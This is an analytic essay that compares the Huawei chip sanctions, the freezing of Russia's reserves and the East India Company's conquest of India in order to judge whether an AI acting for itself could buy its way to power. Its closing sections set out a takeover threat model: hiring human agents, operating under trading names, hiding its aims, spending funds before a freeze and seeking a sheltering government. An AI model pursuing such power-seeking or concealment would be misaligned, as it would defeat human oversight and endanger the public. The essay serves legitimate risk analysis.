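Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, designed its own phone chips and paid TSMC to make them. Huawei accounted for about 14% of TSMC's sales in 2019. In May 2020 the US government required chipmakers anywhere in the world to get a licence before they used American technology to make Huawei's designs. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders and made the last deliveries that September. Huawei could still pay, but TSMC couldn't run its factories without American equipment, so TSMC gave up one of its largest customers. In 2021 Huawei's revenue fell by 29%, partly because it had sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor.

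Huawei recovered by finding other suppliers. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese firm SMIC. American rules couldn't stop SMIC from using machines it already had to make chips for another Chinese company. TSMC had been making chips of that class in volume since 2018, so Huawei was buying technology about five years old. By 2024 its revenue was back to 862 billion yuan, close to the 891 billion of 2020. Huawei's research spending contributed a lot to this recovery, as did the Chinese state, which owns part of SMIC and has put tens of billions of dollars into the country's chip industry.

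Huawei may also have got some chips from TSMC indirectly. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC had by then stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a chip resembling Huawei's design. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. If the chip did come from that order, a disguised buyer got past one of the most closely watched suppliers in the world, at least until someone took the product apart.

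Russia lost access to about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The bank had about $640 billion in reserves at the time, and it kept nearly half of that as deposits and bonds in countries that opposed the invasion. Within days of the invasion, those countries forbade their banks and securities depositories from carrying out the Russian central bank's instructions. Russia still legally owns the assets, but it can't sell or spend them.

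Governments could do this because a bank balance is a bank's promise to pay when the customer asks. To buy a machine with it, the customer needs its own bank to send the money, the seller's bank to accept it and the seller to deliver. A contract also depends on courts and officials. A government can usually give orders to any of these parties that live or do business in its territory.

Cryptocurrency removes some of the parties a state can pressure to block a purchase, but not all of them. Tether, the company that issues the stablecoin North Korea uses, can freeze balances and does so for the police, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. No issuer can freeze bitcoin, or gold in the owner's vault. But the owner still needs a seller who will accept them and isn't afraid of sanctions, and a ledger can't enforce delivery of the goods.

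Having $300 billion frozen did not stop Russia's war. Russia still had its gold and Chinese currency, sold oil and gas to countries that hadn't joined the sanctions, and could tax its people and give orders to its own arms factories. Its economy shrank by just over 1% in 2022 and then grew again. An AI acting for itself might have a large balance but none of these other resources, in which case a similar freeze would take away nearly all of its power.

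### A company that acquired a country

The English East India Company is a better precedent for a buyer becoming a ruler. London merchants founded it in 1600 to trade with Asia. For most of its first 150 years it bought textiles, spices and other goods and kept a few fortified trading posts. Between 1757 and 1803 it took control of much of India with a mainly Indian army.

The East India Company had tried force much earlier, in the late 1680s, when it went to war with the Mughal emperor Aurangzeb, whose empire covered most of India. It lost, and had to apologise and pay a fine of 150,000 rupees before it could trade again. The Company already had money, ships and a royal charter, but the empire was still united. After Aurangzeb died in 1707, the empire broke up into rival states that needed soldiers and loans.

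Bengal, the richest of these states, was the first to fall. Its ruler, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's settlement at Calcutta in 1756. Royal Navy ships and troops under Robert Clive retook it a few months later. The Jagat Seths, Bengal's leading bankers, had also fallen out with Siraj ud-Daulah, and they joined a conspiracy to replace him with his general Mir Jafar. At the battle of Plassey in June 1757, Clive had about 3,000 men and Siraj ud-Daulah about 50,000, but Mir Jafar commanded a large part of that army and kept it out of the fighting.

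The new ruler then paid enormous sums to the Company and its officers, including £234,000 to Clive. Bengal's own elite had promised to pay the Company for changing the government, so at Plassey it was closer to a contractor than to a buyer of Bengal. It stayed on as the strongest military power in the province.

The decisive change came in 1765, when the Mughal emperor granted the East India Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes after another Company victory, at Buxar in 1764. Until then, the Company had shipped silver from Europe to pay for Indian goods. Now it could pay for both its purchases and its soldiers with Indian taxes. Its income came to depend on its ability to force people to pay rather than on finding customers, which is the conversion the purchasing argument requires.

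The taxes also helped the Company borrow money and recruit soldiers. Indian bankers lent to it because it had a steady revenue and usually repaid. Soldiers joined because it paid them more regularly than many Indian rulers did. Its army grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to more than 150,000 in 1805. In 1803 it defeated two of the main leaders of the Marathas, the strongest remaining power in India, and captured Delhi.

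| Step | What money did | What else it took |
|---|---|---|
| Plassey, 1757 | Bankers backed the conspiracy, and its leaders promised the Company large payments | The navy and Clive's troops; a general who wanted the throne |
| Bengal's taxes, 1765 | The Company could pay trained soldiers regularly | Victory at Buxar; a defeated emperor's grant |
| Delhi, 1803 | Loans paid for the war, and offers of money drew away some of the enemy's European officers | A much larger army; Maratha leaders who fought separately |

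The East India Company's power also came from its charter, which gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia and allowed it to raise troops and make war. When the Company ran out of money in 1772, the British government lent it £1.4 million and took more control over how it governed. Parliament ended the Company's rule in 1858, after much of its Bengal army, the hired soldiers who had won it its territory, rebelled and nearly took a large part of that territory away.

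How much money contributed to the conquest is partly a matter of judgement. The Company's defeat under Aurangzeb suggests that money and a charter achieved little against a united state. But other foreign and Indian powers also had armies and faced the same divided country, and better access to credit is one of the main reasons the Company outlasted them. The case supports the claim that an outsider with few people of its own can take over a country by hiring its inhabitants, but only where the inhabitants are already divided and some of them invite the outsider in.

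### Where an AI would differ

An AI could have far more workers of its own than any of these actors had. North Korea has perhaps 3,000 programmers, and an AI could run that many copies of itself in part of a data centre. Copies would not have helped much at Plassey or with the fires in Lithuania, which needed people on the spot. An AI would have to hire those people until robots could replace them, and the record of Russia's recruits suggests it would have trouble getting good work from strangers.

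An AI would also make decisions much faster than the East India Company did. A letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, so the Company's directors often learned about a war after their governors had started it. Copies of an AI could consult each other in seconds. But governments can also act quickly. They froze Russia's reserves in about four days, whereas Huawei needed three years to replace TSMC's most advanced phone chips. An AI that expected a freeze could try to spend its money first, but building factories and getting specialised machines delivered takes much longer than four days, and many large orders at once would alarm the banks.

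Secrecy would be a bigger handicap for an AI than for most of these buyers. The East India Company borrowed cheaply and recruited easily because lenders and recruits knew who it was and that it paid. Huawei could negotiate openly with SMIC. An AI that had to conceal what it was could not show a banker its record, unless it had built one under a trading name, and it could not announce that it was recruiting 100,000 people. It would be limited, like North Korea, to many small jobs through many intermediaries. Secrecy would matter less if governments tolerated businesses run by AI, because the AI would then have to conceal only its aims.

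All of these actors had a home state, which is their most important difference from an AI acting for itself. Eight other defendants in the New Jersey case were still at large in April 2026, when a court sent the two New Jersey men to prison. Russian officers can organise sabotage from Moscow without much fear of arrest. Huawei had China's support, and the East India Company had the navy, the charter and the loan of 1773. An AI acting for itself runs on computers in some state's territory, and the government there can seize them or cut off the power. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs avoid this by setting up a hidden headquarters that eventually becomes too strong to attack, but none of the actors described here had to build a refuge from nothing.

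An AI might instead find a government willing to shelter it in return for money, research or help against a rival. Some governments would be tempted, as Bengal's bankers and generals were by the Company's troops. The AI would have somewhere to keep its computers, and the country's courts might enforce its contracts. But the government could demand more for its protection at any time, which is another case of hold-up, and an AI with no other country to move to would find it hard to refuse.
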